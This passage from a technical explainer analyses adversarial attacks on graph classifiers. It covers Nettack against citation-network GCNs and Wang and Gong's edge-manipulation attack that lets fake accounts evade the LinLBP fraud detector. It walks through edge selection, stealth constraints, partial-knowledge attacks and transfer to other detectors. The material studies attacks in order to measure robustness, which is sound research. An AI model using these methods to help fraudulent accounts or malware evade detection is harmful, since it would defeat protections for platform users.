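With self-links counted, T has degree 2, and A and B have degree 3. The entry of $\hat{A}$ from T to itself is therefore 1/2, and the entry from T to A is $1/\sqrt{2\cdot3}=0.408$. T can reach itself in two steps by using its self-link twice or by going to A and back, which gives a weight of 0.5² + 0.408² = 0.417. The same calculation gives 0.340 for A and 0.136 for B. C and D are more than two steps from T, so their weights are zero. T's margin is −0.417 − 0.340 − 0.136 = −0.89, so the surrogate labels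 T correctly.

The attacker may change T's citations or add one word to T. Adding the word would shift the contribution of T's own text by 0.6 towards theory.

| Change | T's margin afterwards |
|---|---|
| Link T to D | −0.33 |
| Link T to C | −0.45 |
| Add the word to T | −0.64 |
| Link T to B | −0.79 |
| Delete the link from T to A | −1.00 |

Nettack links T to D rather than C. Both are equally strong examples of theory papers, but D has fewer citations, so D's features reach T with more weight. Linking T to C would also give more weight to B, which C cites, and this would work against the attacker.

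The margin is still negative, so the attacker needs a second step. All five papers now form a ring. Deleting the link from T to A was the worst choice in the first step because it would have left T with only its own words, which are about neural networks. It is now the best choice because it leaves T connected to D and, through D, to C, which takes the margin to +0.06. The algorithm scores every candidate again after each change because one change can alter the effect of the others.

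In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran Nettack on a paper with three links in the Cora-ML citation graph. Nettack removed a link to a paper that shared some of the target's words and added links to two papers that shared none. It could also have changed the target's words, but didn't. In their tests, attacks that changed only features generally failed to change the target's class.

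### Staying inconspicuous

A budget limits how much the attacker changes, but even a few changes can look odd. So Zügner and colleagues also rule out edges that disturb the network's degree distribution and words that don't fit the paper they're added to.

In many real networks, the degrees roughly follow a power law, with many nodes of low degree and a few of very high degree. For each candidate edge, the attacker fits a power law to the degrees in the original graph, another to the degrees in the altered graph, and a third to both sets together. If $l$ is the log-likelihood of each fit, the test statistic is

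$$\Lambda=2\,\big(l_{\text{original}}+l_{\text{altered}}-l_{\text{together}}\big)$$

A large $\Lambda$ means that two separate power laws describe the graphs much better than one does. Nettack accepts an edge only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. Two independent samples from the same power law would exceed that value 95% of the time, so the limit seems extremely strict. It is less strict than it seems, because the altered graph is no independent sample. It is a copy of the original with a few edges flipped, and two identical graphs have a $\Lambda$ of exactly 0. (In December 2021, Zügner and colleagues corrected a sign error in the likelihood formula, in both the paper and the code. The published experiments may have used the faulty version.)

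The rule for words is based on a random walk, which starts from one of the paper's words, chosen at random, and moves to a random word that has appeared together with it in some paper. Nettack may add a new word if the chance of arriving at it is more than half of the highest chance any word could have. Suppose a paper contains just "bayesian", which has appeared with 10 other words, and "approach", which has appeared with 1,000. A word that has appeared with both would have the highest possible chance, ½ · 1/10 + ½ · 1/1,000 = 0.0505, so the threshold is about 0.025. A word that has appeared only with "bayesian" has a chance of 0.05 and passes. One that has appeared only with "approach" has a chance of 0.0005 and fails, because "approach" has appeared with so many other words.

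Without the rule, the words Nettack changed most often in neural-network papers included "efforts" and "david", whereas with it they included "probabilistic" and "bayesian". The attack on the surrogate still succeeded under both constraints and needed about three changes on average when it could alter both edges and words.

However, the degree test does not check which nodes are linked to each other. In Wu, Wang and colleagues' example, the target's two new neighbours shared no words with it, and neither constraint forbids that.

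### How much carried over

Zügner and colleagues tested the attack on Cora-ML, on a second citation network called Citeseer, and on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs that has links but no features. They labelled 20% of the nodes, using half to train the surrogate and half to decide when to stop training. They picked 40 targets from the unlabelled nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the widest margins, the 10 with the narrowest, and 20 at random. For each target, they set the budget to its degree plus two and retrained every victim ten times on the altered graph. They repeated the procedure for five random splits of the data. Later researchers have criticised the choice of targets.

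The victims were an ordinary GCN, DeepWalk and the Column Network, another neural network in which nodes pass information to their neighbours. DeepWalk uses no features, so the attacks on it changed only edges. The table gives the share of targets that each victim classified correctly. The "gradient" attack picks edges by the gradient, and the "random" attack links the target to random nodes of other classes. In the indirect version of Nettack, the attacker controls five random neighbours of the target but can't change the target directly.

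| Network and victim | Clean | Nettack | Gradient | Random | Indirect Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Cora-ML, Column Network | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| PolBlogs, GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| PolBlogs, Column Network | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| PolBlogs, DeepWalk | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

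The clean figures come from Zügner and colleagues' conference poster. Their paper swaps the figures for the Column Network and DeepWalk, which can't be right, because the indirect attack would then have improved DeepWalk's accuracy on PolBlogs from 0.63 to 0.91. The slides from their talk list DeepWalk at 83.8% on clean Cora-ML, in line with the poster.

The surrogate had classified every target correctly before the attack, so its error started at 0 and can't have risen by more than 1. The transfer ratio is therefore at least as large as the rise in the victim's error. On Cora-ML, the ratio is at least 0.89 for the GCN, 0.82 for DeepWalk and 0.65 for the Column Network. Results on Citeseer were similar. Removing the nonlinearity and ignoring the retraining evidently weakened the attack very little against a GCN, and the edge changes also caused errors in DeepWalk, which learns from random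 walks.

The budget was generous, though. It was the target's degree plus two, so an attacker could add more neighbours than the target already had. Spending that budget on random links to other classes lowered the GCN's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.61 on Cora-ML, and to 0.36 on PolBlogs. The difference is probably because PolBlogs has only two classes, so all of a target's random links go to the same opposing class. The rest of the damage came from Nettack's careful choice of edges. Targets with many links were only slightly harder to fool. After the attack, the victim correctly classified 5% of those with at least 100 links and 0.3% of those with one to five.

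The Column Network on PolBlogs is the clear exception. Nettack left 47% of its targets correctly classified, but the sources disagree on the accuracy before the attack. The poster gives 63%, which makes the drop 16 percentage points. The 2019 summary by Zügner and colleagues gives 82% before the attack and 46% after it, a drop of 36 points. Both drops are far smaller than the GCN's 87 or 88 points on the same dataset.

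Indirect attacks also transferred much less. On Cora-ML they left between 59% and 68% of the targets correctly classified, and the GCN misclassified fewer targets under these attacks than when random links were attached directly to the target. On PolBlogs they hardly worked. A linked neighbour passes on only part of what it receives, and the target's many other neighbours dilute that part further. The average PolBlogs node has about 27 links, so five neighbours are a small share.

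### Attacking from a fragment of the graph

The attacker had the complete graph in all these tests, but Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack with only part of Cora-ML. They trained the surrogate on that part, then copied Nettack's changes into the full graph and trained the GCN on it. With 10% of the graph, a direct attack still significantly reduced the GCN's margins, although it needed more changes than with the full graph. An indirect attack needed about 75% of the graph to succeed.

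They built the 10% fragment outwards from the target, adding its neighbours, then the neighbours' neighbours, and so on until the fragment was large enough. The surrogate's prediction for the target depends only on nodes within two links, so most of what it needs is likely to be in the fragment. A web crawler that starts from the fraudster's own account would collect data in the same order, so the test is realistic for that kind of attacker. It is weak evidence about an attacker who has a random tenth of the nodes. The victim was also always a GCN, the model that the surrogate imitates.

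Indirect attacks may need more of the graph because each change has a weaker effect, so the attacker has to find better nodes to link to. In a network with homophily, nodes close to the target mostly share its class, and the useful nodes are further away.

### Why the gradient of an edge is often wrong

Zügner and colleagues compared the gradients for individual edges with the true changes in the loss when they flipped those edges. The two often differed in size and sometimes in sign.

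Both errors appear in the chain of five papers. The slope of T's margin with respect to a new link to D starts at 1.26, but the complete link raises the margin by only 0.56, because the degrees of T and D grow as the link gets stronger and each further bit of link adds less. For the existing link between T and A, the slope has the wrong sign, predicting that deletion will raise the margin by 0.05 when it actually lowers it by 0.11. When the link is weakened slightly, T loses more support from A and B than it gains from the added weight on its own words. But when the link is deleted, T's own words get their full weight of 1, which more than makes up for the loss.

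This error comes from the scaling by degree and would exist even in a purely linear model. The nonlinearity in a real GCN adds another error. Wu, Wang and colleagues give the simplest example, ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Its output rises by 1 when the input goes from 0 to 1, but software computes its gradient at 0 as 0, so an estimate based on that gradient would show no change.

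They fix both problems with integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between "no edge" and "edge". With 20 points, the average closely matched the true effect of removing each edge in an example they checked. When they attacked 100 nodes per network, 4% to 6% of the nodes stayed correctly classified with plain gradients, compared with 0% to 1% with integrated gradients.

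Plain gradients can be badly wrong about individual edges and still produce an effective attack if the budget is large enough. On Cora-ML, the gradient attack in Zügner and colleagues' table was almost as good as Nettack against the GCN. The gap was much larger on PolBlogs, where the gradient attack left 41% of targets correctly classified and Nettack left 6%. The PolBlogs comparison is also cleaner, because the dataset has no node features and both attacks could change only edges. But Wu, Wang and colleagues' plain-gradient attack left only 4% on PolBlogs, so the success of a gradient attack must depend heavily on how it uses the gradient.

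Gradients on edges are also unreliable because they vary with the surrogate's random starting weights, and this matters especially for transfer. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, retrained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph from different starting weights and recorded the gradient for two edges. The gradient averaged about 0.004 for the first edge and 0.007 for the second, and changing the second was indeed more effective. But the values varied so much that an attacker who trained only one surrogate could easily have picked the wrong edge. Random changes to the node features, too small to matter for classification, also shifted the gradient.

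They built an attack that corrects for all three problems and aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph. They tested it on victims that retrained after the attacker had changed 5% of the edges. On Cora, it reduced a GCN's accuracy from 81.7% to 73.7%, compared with 75.8% for the best earlier attack. Accuracy was 74.6% without the averaging along the flip, 74.5% without the averaging over noisy features, and 75.2% without the gradients carried over from earlier steps, which smooth out the effect of the random starting weights. Each correction therefore lowered accuracy by roughly one percentage point, and the instability of the surrogate mattered at least as much as the jump from 0 to 1.

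### What the linear model keeps and loses

A linear surrogate would be a poor choice if a GCN's accuracy depended heavily on its nonlinearity. In *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the same linear model as a classifier. It was about as accurate as a GCN on three citation networks: 81.0% against 81.4% on Cora, 71.9% against 70.9% on Citeseer, and 78.9% against 79.0% on Pubmed. They conclude that a GCN probably gets most of its power from spreading features along the links, which the linear model also does, rather than from nonlinear processing of the features, which it omits. Omitting this processing matters more for predicting properties of whole molecules, where the linear model's average error was 0.03, against 0.01 for more elaborate networks.

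The two models can be equally accurate and still fail on different altered graphs, so the attack results are better evidence for the surrogate than these scores are. Another advantage of the linear model is that the random starting weights hardly matter if the attacker trains $W$ as a single matrix. Training is then ordinary logistic regression on features already spread along the links, a problem with no separate local optima. Across ten runs on Cora, the linear model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.0 points, compared with 0.4 for the GCN. This should reduce the instability that Liu and colleagues found.

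Keeping the surrogate's weights fixed probably weakens the attack only slightly, since changing a few edges around one target shouldn't shift the victim's weights much during retraining. On Cora-ML, the retrained GCN classifies only 0.01 of the targets correctly, which suggests that the shift rarely restores the correct prediction.

GCN-like surrogates remain the standard choice. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* uses the linear model for networks too large for Nettack, and at least five of the seven attacks that Ngo and colleagues re-tested in 2026 rely on a GCN surrogate.

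These surrogates also keep the GCN's way of weighting neighbours, which affects the edges they favour. *DeepInsight* (2021), a study of how to detect such attacks, notes that Nettack tends to give the target new neighbours with few links, like paper D in the chain. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the extended version of the Nettack paper, treats such patterns as a first step towards detection. This preference helps against a GCN but does not directly help against LinLBP, which ignores how many links a neighbour has. Wang and Gong found that Nettack's edges produced false negative rates of at most 0.33 on detectors that pass scores between nodes.

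## Attacking a fraud detector with the wrong parameters, labels and graph

An attacker needs a better surrogate than Nettack's linear GCN to fool a detector that passes scores between accounts. Wang and Gong made the first systematic study of such attacks in 2019, attacking LinLBP. They began with an attacker who knows everything about the detector. Then they withheld from the attacker the detector's parameters, its labelled accounts and most of the normal accounts in the graph, and measured how many target accounts still escaped detection.

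One of their two reasons for choosing LinLBP was its accuracy. Wang and colleagues had tested a detector of this kind, SybilSCAR, on Twitter. Of the 10,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious, 95.8% were fraudulent, compared with 77.5% for a detector that used ordinary loopy belief propagation and 0.33% for SybilRank.

The other reason was convenience, because a new link in LinLBP always has weight $w$ and doesn't change the other weights. In a random-walk detector, a new link changes how much the two accounts it connects pass along their other links. A newer method that learns its edge weights is more accurate than LinLBP, but it relearns them whenever the graph changes, so the effect of one new link is hard to predict.

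### From yes-or-no choices to a gradient

The attacker has a set $T$ of target accounts and wants the detector to classify all of them as normal. For each pair of accounts $u$ and $v$, let $B_{uv}$ be 1 if the attacker flips the pair (adds a missing link or deletes an existing one) and 0 otherwise. Each flip has a cost $C_{uv}$, and no account may have more than $K$ flips. The attacker's problem is then

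$$\min_{B}\;\sum_{u<v}B_{uv}C_{uv}\quad\text{with}\quad \text{FNR}=1,\quad B_{uv}\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_v B_{uv}\le K$$

where the false negative rate covers only the targets.

Solving this exactly is infeasible. Epinions, one of the test graphs, has more than 11 billion pairs of accounts once it includes the fraudulent ones. Wang and Gong therefore consider only the roughly 15 million pairs that include a target, since the attacker cannot change most links between two normal users. They also let each $B_{uv}$ take any value from 0 to 1 during the search.

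The condition FNR = 1 means that every target's final score $p_u$ is negative. A gradient can't handle a condition that is either true or false, so they replace it with a penalty:

$$F(B)=\sum_{\text{pairs}}B_{uv}C_{uv}+\lambda\sum_{u\in T}p_u$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much cost a drop in a target's score is worth. If $\lambda$ is 1,000, a drop of 0.005 is worth 5 units of cost.

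One difficulty remains, which is that every flip can affect every score in the graph. LinLBP computes its scores in rounds, though, and the attack makes use of this by alternating between scores and edges:

1. Update all the scores once, using the LinLBP rule on the graph as altered so far.
2. Hold the scores fixed and improve each target's values of $B$ with four gradient steps, keeping them between 0 and 1 and their sum within $K$.
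3. Turn values above 0.5 into 1 and the rest into 0, with at most $K$ flips per target. Flip a pair of targets only if the calculations for both of them call for it.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop when the false negative rate no longer changes or after ten rounds.

The gradient in step 2 is simple. While $v$'s score is fixed, a link to $v$ contributes $w\,p_v$ to the target's next score. A flip therefore changes the objective by

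$$\Delta F=\begin{cases}C_{uv}+\lambda w\,p_v & \text{if it adds a link}\\[2pt] C_{uv}-\lambda w\,p_v & \text{if it deletes one}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ = 1,000, $w$ = 0.01 and each flip adds 1 to the objective. Befriending an account with a score of −0.5 changes the objective by 1 − 5 = −4, so it is worth doing. Befriending one with a score of −0.05 changes it by 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so it isn't. A larger $\lambda$ makes it worth befriending accounts with negative scores closer to 0. If $\lambda$ is too small, hardly any flip lowers the objective. This fits Wang and Gong's results on Facebook, where the attack became effective once $\lambda$ passed about 100 and further increases made little difference.

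In a GCN, the gradient of an edge can be badly wrong because the weights depend on the accounts' degrees. In LinLBP, half a link has exactly half the effect of a complete link on the target's next score, so the gradient is exact for one round. The remaining error comes from treating the other accounts' scores as fixed, and step 1 of the next round partly corrects it. The whole attack took about 10 seconds on Facebook.

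The penalty keeps rewarding lower scores after a target has escaped. With 100 targets and 20 flips each, the attack could make 2,000 changes, and it usually made nearly all of them. It used the full 2,000 even on a graph of Enron emails, where every target escaped, so the results don't show how few changes would have been enough. But pushing scores lower than necessary probably helps an attacker whose surrogate is inaccurate, since it leaves room for error.

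### What the attacker achieves with full knowledge

Wang and Gong tested the attack on four graphs. The links are friendships on Facebook, emails between Enron addresses, trust between reviewers on the site Epinions, and mutual follows on Twitter. They used 100 targets and $K$ = 20 except when testing the effect of a setting. The detector had 100 accounts labelled fraudulent and 100 labelled normal, or 3,000 of each on Twitter.

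Only the Twitter graph has real fraudsters, 145,183 accounts that Twitter had suspended. For the other three graphs, Wang and Gong treated the original accounts as normal, made a copy of the whole graph, called the copies fraudulent and added links between the two halves. This removes any difference in structure between fraudsters and normal users, but real fraudsters are unlikely to befriend each other in exactly the same pattern as normal users.

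The table gives the false negative rate after the attack, which was 0 for all of these targets beforehand. "Connected" targets, the default, are fraudulent accounts that form one linked group. The numbers of accounts leave out the fraudulent copies.

| Graph | Accounts | Average links | Random targets | Connected targets | Connected targets, unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4,039 | 44 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
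| Enron | 33,696 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Epinions | 75,877 | 21 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Twitter | 21,297,772 | 25 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Two simpler attacks can serve as baselines to show how much of this is due to the optimisation. One adds random links, which should achieve little on the three copied graphs because half of all accounts are fraudulent and the new friends' scores would roughly cancel out.

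The other baseline deletes links to fraudsters and adds links to random normal accounts. An average Facebook target has 44 friends, mostly fraudsters. Deleting ten fraudsters and adding ten normal accounts leaves 34 fraudsters and 10 normal friends, and any other split of the 20 changes leaves the same gap of 24. If all friends had equally strong scores, the detector would still catch this target. The optimised attack therefore has to find normal accounts with unusually strong scores, or lower the scores of the target's fraudulent friends. It can lower those scores when the friends are targets too, which is probably why connected targets escaped more often than random ones.

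On Enron, however, the average target has only 11 links. The attacker's budget is large enough to delete all of them and still add nine links to normal addresses, which requires almost no optimisation. The perfect result on Enron is therefore due more to the budget than to the attack method.

The last column of the table uses more realistic link costs. Changing a link between two fraudsters costs 1 unit, changing a link to one of 100 normal accounts that the attacker has hijacked costs 10, and changing a link to any other normal account costs 100. On the three copied graphs, the attack spent an average of 9 to 13 units per change, so at most about one change in eight can have involved a normal account that the attacker hadn't hijacked. Even so, between 68% and 92% of the targets escaped detection.

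The attack is also easy to notice. Links carry scores in both directions, so accounts newly linked to the targets start to look fraudulent. With equal costs and connected targets, the share of normal accounts that the detector flagged rose from 1% to 11% on Facebook and from 0 to 10% on Epinions. Wang and Gong call this a slight increase, but on Epinions it amounts to about 7,500 honest reviewers, and moderators would presumably hear complaints.

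### Guessing the parameters

An attacker who doesn't know the size $\theta$ of the prior scores or the edge weight $w$ has to guess. On Epinions, Wang and Gong found that the guess for $\theta$ hardly mattered. The guess for $w$ mattered somewhat. The false negative rate was close to 1 when the guess was near the true weight of 0.01, and it fell as the guess rose. But at 0.5, the largest weight that LinLBP allows, it was still 0.88, or about 89% of what the attacker achieved with full knowledge. (An earlier version of the paper gives the true weight as 0.05 and reports the same 0.88, so the guess was either 50 or 10 times too large.)

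Not knowing $\theta$ hardly handicaps the attacker, for a mathematical reason. Gatterbauer, Günnemann and colleagues proved in *Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation* (2014) that, for a closely related method, multiplying all the prior scores by a constant multiplies all the final scores by the same constant. Doubling $\theta$ therefore doubles every score and changes no label. The attacker's search weighs scores against costs, so a wrong $\theta$ has the same effect there as a different $\lambda$, but the attack works with any $\lambda$ that is large enough.

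The weight is different, because it affects how far labels reach. After $t$ rounds, the scores are

$$\mathbf{p}^{(t)}=\mathbf{q}+w\mathbf{A}\mathbf{q}+w^2\mathbf{A}^2\mathbf{q}+\dots+w^t\mathbf{A}^t\mathbf{q}$$

The term with $w^k$ adds up all the routes of $k$ links from labelled accounts to a given account. If $w$ is very small, the shortest routes outweigh the rest, and each account takes the label of the nearest labelled accounts. Gatterbauer and colleagues proved this for their method and compared the method with a version that counts only the nearest labelled accounts. On an artificial graph, the two agreed on more than 98.6% of labels, although the largest coupling strength they tried (the counterpart of $w$) was 200,000 times the smallest.

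A weight of 0.5 is far outside that range. The same paper shows that the scores settle only if the weight is smaller than one divided by the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbf{A}$. That eigenvalue is at least the average number of links, which is 21 on Epinions, so the limit there is below 0.05. With a weight of 0.5, the scores grow in every round. But the attack runs for at most ten rounds and uses the scores only to find the accounts with the most negative ones. When $w$ is this large, the last term of the sum outweighs the rest. Its factor $w^t$ is the same for every account, so the exact weight has little effect on the order of the accounts, just as when it is very small.

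What changes between the two extremes is which normal accounts look most useful. Suppose the attacker can befriend one of two accounts. The first has a single friend whom the moderators have marked normal. The second has no such friend, but it has 30 unchecked friends who each have one. Counting only these routes, and taking $\theta$ = 0.5, their scores are:

| Account | Score with $w$ = 0.01 | Score with $w$ = 0.5 |
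|---|---|---|
| One labelled friend | −0.005 | −0.25 |
| 30 unchecked friends, each with one labelled friend | −0.0015 | −3.75 |

If the victim uses a weight of 0.01 and the attacker guesses 0.5, the surrogate ranks the second account first. On the victim, that account is only 30% as useful as the first account, but it still helps the attacker because its score is negative in both models. In a network with strong homophily, most normal accounts have more routes, both short and long, to labelled normal accounts than to labelled fraudsters. A wrong weight therefore leads the attacker to inefficient links far more often than to links that harm the attack, and with 20 changes per target the attacker can tolerate some inefficient ones.

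### Guessing which accounts the moderators checked

The attacker may also not know which accounts the detector's owner has labelled. Wang and Gong's attacker builds a substitute training set by labelling some of the attacker's own accounts as fraudulent and an equal number of other accounts as normal. On Epinions, the false negative rate rose steeply and then levelled off as this set grew, eventually reaching the rate for an attacker with full knowledge.

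A small set probably does badly because the surrogate overrates the accounts in it. Each account the attacker picks as a normal example starts with a score of −0.5 in the surrogate, which makes it one of the best accounts to befriend. In the victim, the same account is most likely unchecked. If it has one friend whom the moderators have marked normal, its score is −0.005, a hundredth of what the surrogate predicts. With more examples, spread over the whole graph, the surrogate's scores depend less on which accounts the attacker picked and more on how well connected each account is to normal users, which also affects the victim's scores.

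These substitute labels were unusually good, though, because all the fraudsters on the copied graphs belong to the attacker and every other account is normal. On a real network, an attacker who samples strangers as normal examples will sometimes pick another criminal's account. About 5% of the Twitter accounts with known labels were fraudulent, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 160 fraudulent accounts. That may not matter much, since Wang and colleagues found that SybilSCAR still works well when some labels are wrong, and a surrogate of the same type should too.

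### Seeing a fifth of the normal accounts

To test an attacker who knows only part of the graph, Wang and Gong started from a random normal account and added its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, until they had a chosen share of all normal accounts. They computed the attack on these accounts and the fraudulent ones, then ran the detector on the complete graph with the attacker's changes. On Epinions, an attacker who knew 20% of the normal accounts did nearly as well as one who knew the complete graph.

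A fifth of Epinions contains about 15,000 normal reviewers, and the attacker needs at most 20 of them for each target. Those 20 only have to be good enough, not the best in the network, and a crawl that follows links tends to reach well-connected accounts early. Zügner and colleagues found a similar result for direct attacks when they tested Nettack on graph fragments, but their fragments grew outwards from the target.

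The 20% figure understates what the attacker knew. The attacker also knew all the fraudulent accounts and every link between them, and those accounts make up half of the network in a copied graph. In total, the attacker could see about 60% of the accounts. Assuming that fraudsters know their own accounts is reasonable, but those accounts would be a much smaller share of a real social network.

### When all three are missing

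Finally, Wang and Gong combined the three gaps in the attacker's knowledge. By default, this attacker sees 20% of the normal accounts, builds its own training set of 400 accounts (3,000 on Twitter) and uses a weight of 0.05. They varied one of these settings at a time. On Epinions, the false negative rate followed the same patterns as when only one piece of knowledge was missing. They report similar patterns on Facebook, Enron and Twitter, for both the separate and the combined gaps. The Twitter result is the most valuable of these because the fraudsters in that dataset are real and the attacker's own accounts don't make up half of the graph.

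This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need the detector's exact settings, but it doesn't test the worst case. Only one item varied at a time, while the other two stayed at values that had already worked well, so a weight of 0.5 was never combined with a handful of labels and a small fragment of the graph. The default weight may also not be a wrong guess. It is five times the true weight according to the published paper, but equal to the true weight according to the earlier version.

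The attacker also had the large advantage of knowing throughout that the victim used LinLBP, so all of these surrogates used the right rule, but with the wrong inputs. Wang and Gong separately tested the same edges on detectors with other rules.

### A stand-in from a different network

Wang and Gong's attacker has a piece of the victim's graph. Two years earlier, in *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017) had tried a stand-in graph that shared almost nothing with the victim's. Their victim was Pleiades, a commercial system that looks for malware whose operators control it through long lists of computer-generated domain names. Most of these names don't exist, so infected computers produce many failed lookups. Pleiades builds a graph that links each computer to the names it failed to find, groups names that the same computers looked up, and classifies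 each group.

The attacker controlled ten infected computers that looked up 618 such names. The attack was to use fewer names, or have fewer computers look up each one, until the clustering put the group in a huge cluster of unrelated names. This makes the malware harder to control, so the attacker wants to cut as little as possible and needs a network to test on. For this, Chen and colleagues used one day of traffic from a university, with 8,782 computers and about 210,000 failed names. The real network belonged to a telecommunications company and had about 262,000 computers a day. Only 227 of the university's names appeared in the company's data.

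Every setting that hid the names in the university network, the attacker's stand-in, also hid them in the real network, but many settings that worked in the real network failed in the stand-in. This is because the real network is larger. The clustering method represents the whole graph in a fixed number of dimensions, so it loses small groups more easily in a larger network. When Chen and colleagues kept only 10% of the real network's computers, the attack failed in most settings. They conclude that an attacker should choose a stand-in smaller than the real network. The attacker will then give up more names than necessary, but the attack will work. If the stand-in is too large, the attacker may give up too few names and get caught.

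The stand-in mainly provided certainty. An attacker without one, who chose the settings at random, would have succeeded about 75% of the time.

This attacker did know the clustering method and its parameters, and here a wrong parameter could get the attacker caught. When Pleiades used 35 dimensions, the attacker could hide 380 names that all ten computers looked up. The limit was about 160 names with 80 dimensions and about 60 with 200. A system that used 80 dimensions would probably catch an attacker who planned for 35 and kept 380 names. A wrong number of dimensions changes the limit that the attacker has to stay under, whereas a wrong weight in LinLBP changes the order of many accounts, nearly all of which would serve the purpose.

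## Do edges chosen for one classifier fool the others?

Guessing LinLBP's edge weight wrongly does an attacker little harm. But the attacker may also be wrong about the classifier itself, in which case the surrogate combines the neighbours' scores differently from the victim. To measure how much this matters, Wang and Gong chose edges using LinLBP, changed the graph accordingly and ran seven other classifiers on it. The attacker knew the complete graph and the labelled accounts, and was wrong only about the classifier.

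Three of the seven pass scores between accounts, as LinLBP does: loopy belief propagation (LBP), joint weight learning and propagation (JWP), and a random-walk detector that divides each account's score among its friends. JWP, the newer method, learns its edge weights and gives a link more weight if the two accounts currently seem to have the same label.

The other four learn a vector of numbers for each account and classify the vectors. LINE gives similar vectors to accounts that are friends or have many friends in common. DeepWalk gives similar vectors to accounts that often appear near each other on its random walks. Node2vec also uses random walks, but they can be tuned to stay close to their starting point or move farther away. The GCN learns its vectors and the classification together.

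### From LinLBP to its relatives

The table gives the false negative rates on Facebook for 100 connected targets, with 20 changes per target and equal costs.

| Victim | Before the attack | After the attack | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinLBP | 0 | 0.94 | 1 |
| JWP | 0 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| LBP | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Random walk | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LINE | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| DeepWalk | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
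| node2vec | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GCN | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The attack lost almost none of its effectiveness on the three detectors that spread scores, but these detectors are closely related to the surrogate. *Interpreting Graph-based Sybil Detection Methods as Low-Pass Filtering* (2022) describes SybilSCAR, the detector whose code Wang and Gong used for LinLBP, as a way of spreading scores that resembles a random walk and approximates LBP. JWP uses the same kind of rule.

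The result for JWP is still a little surprising, because its learned weights should reduce the influence of links between fraudsters and normal accounts, which are the links the attacker adds. A likely reason is that this protection works only while JWP still classifies the target as fraudulent. Once enough added links have pushed the target's score below zero, JWP treats them as links between two normal accounts and gives them more weight.

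The random-walk result differs from the small example at the start, in which two new friendships fooled LinLBP but not a detector that divides scores among friends, because Wang and Gong's attacker had 20 changes per target and kept lowering the scores after the target had escaped. This left a margin for differences between the two rules. The margin was smaller when the targets were random accounts and couldn't help each other escape. The random-walk detector then missed 68% of them, up from 13%, for a ratio of 0.71.

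### Other targets and other graphs

The next table gives transfer ratios for random targets on Facebook and for connected targets on the other three graphs, again with equal costs. Wang and Gong's computer didn't have enough memory to run the GCN on Epinions or any of the four vector-learning methods on Twitter.

| Victim | Facebook, random targets | Enron | Epinions | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
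| JWP | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| LBP | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Random walk | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LINE | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.66 | – |
| DeepWalk | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.30 | – |
| node2vec | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.33 | – |
| GCN | 0.51 | 0.30 | – | – |

The detectors that pass scores have the highest ratios on every graph, including Twitter, where the fraudsters are real. The order among the most resistant victims is less stable. On Facebook, the GCN was the most resistant when the targets were connected, but DeepWalk and node2vec had lower ratios than the GCN when the targets were random.

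Some of the ratios are low because the victim performed poorly even before the attack. DeepWalk had already missed 45% of the connected targets on Epinions, so its ratio couldn't have exceeded 0.56. It had also missed 55% of the random targets there, worse than a coin toss, so attacking it is a poor test of transfer.

A fairer measure for such victims is the share of previously caught targets that they lost. For LINE, this was at least 85% on Facebook, 98% on Enron and 94% on Epinions, making it nearly as vulnerable as the detectors that pass scores. The GCN's net loss was 52% on Facebook and 42% on Enron, so it did resist the attack, although it still ended up missing about half of the targets.

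More damage to the surrogate also didn't always mean more damage to the victim. Wang and Gong repeated the attack with edge costs drawn at random from 1 to 10. For random targets on Epinions, this reduced LinLBP's false negative rate from 0.98 to 0.94 but raised DeepWalk's from 0.65 to 0.85. With the more realistic costs on Facebook, where links to most normal accounts had high costs, LinLBP's rate for connected targets fell from 0.94 to 0.68. The GCN's rate fell much less, from 0.54 to 0.45, so its transfer ratio rose to 0.59.

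### Nettack's edges on the same victims

Wang and Gong also tested the opposite direction with Nettack, which picks edges using a linear GCN. On Facebook, Nettack made the same number of changes to the same connected targets as their own attack. It took nine hours, compared with ten seconds for theirs, so they didn't try it on the larger graphs. The table gives the false negative rates after each attack.

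| Victim | Edges chosen with Nettack | Edges chosen with LinLBP |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| LINE | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Random walk | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| LBP | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| LinLBP | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| JWP | 0.13 | 0.93 |

Each attack did best on the kind of model it was designed for, but the LinLBP edges transferred much better to the GCN than Nettack's edges did to LinLBP. The LinLBP edges did 83% as much damage to the GCN as Nettack's did (a rise of 0.49 against 0.59), while Nettack's edges did only 23% as much damage to LinLBP as the LinLBP edges did. The size of this asymmetry depends on the measure.

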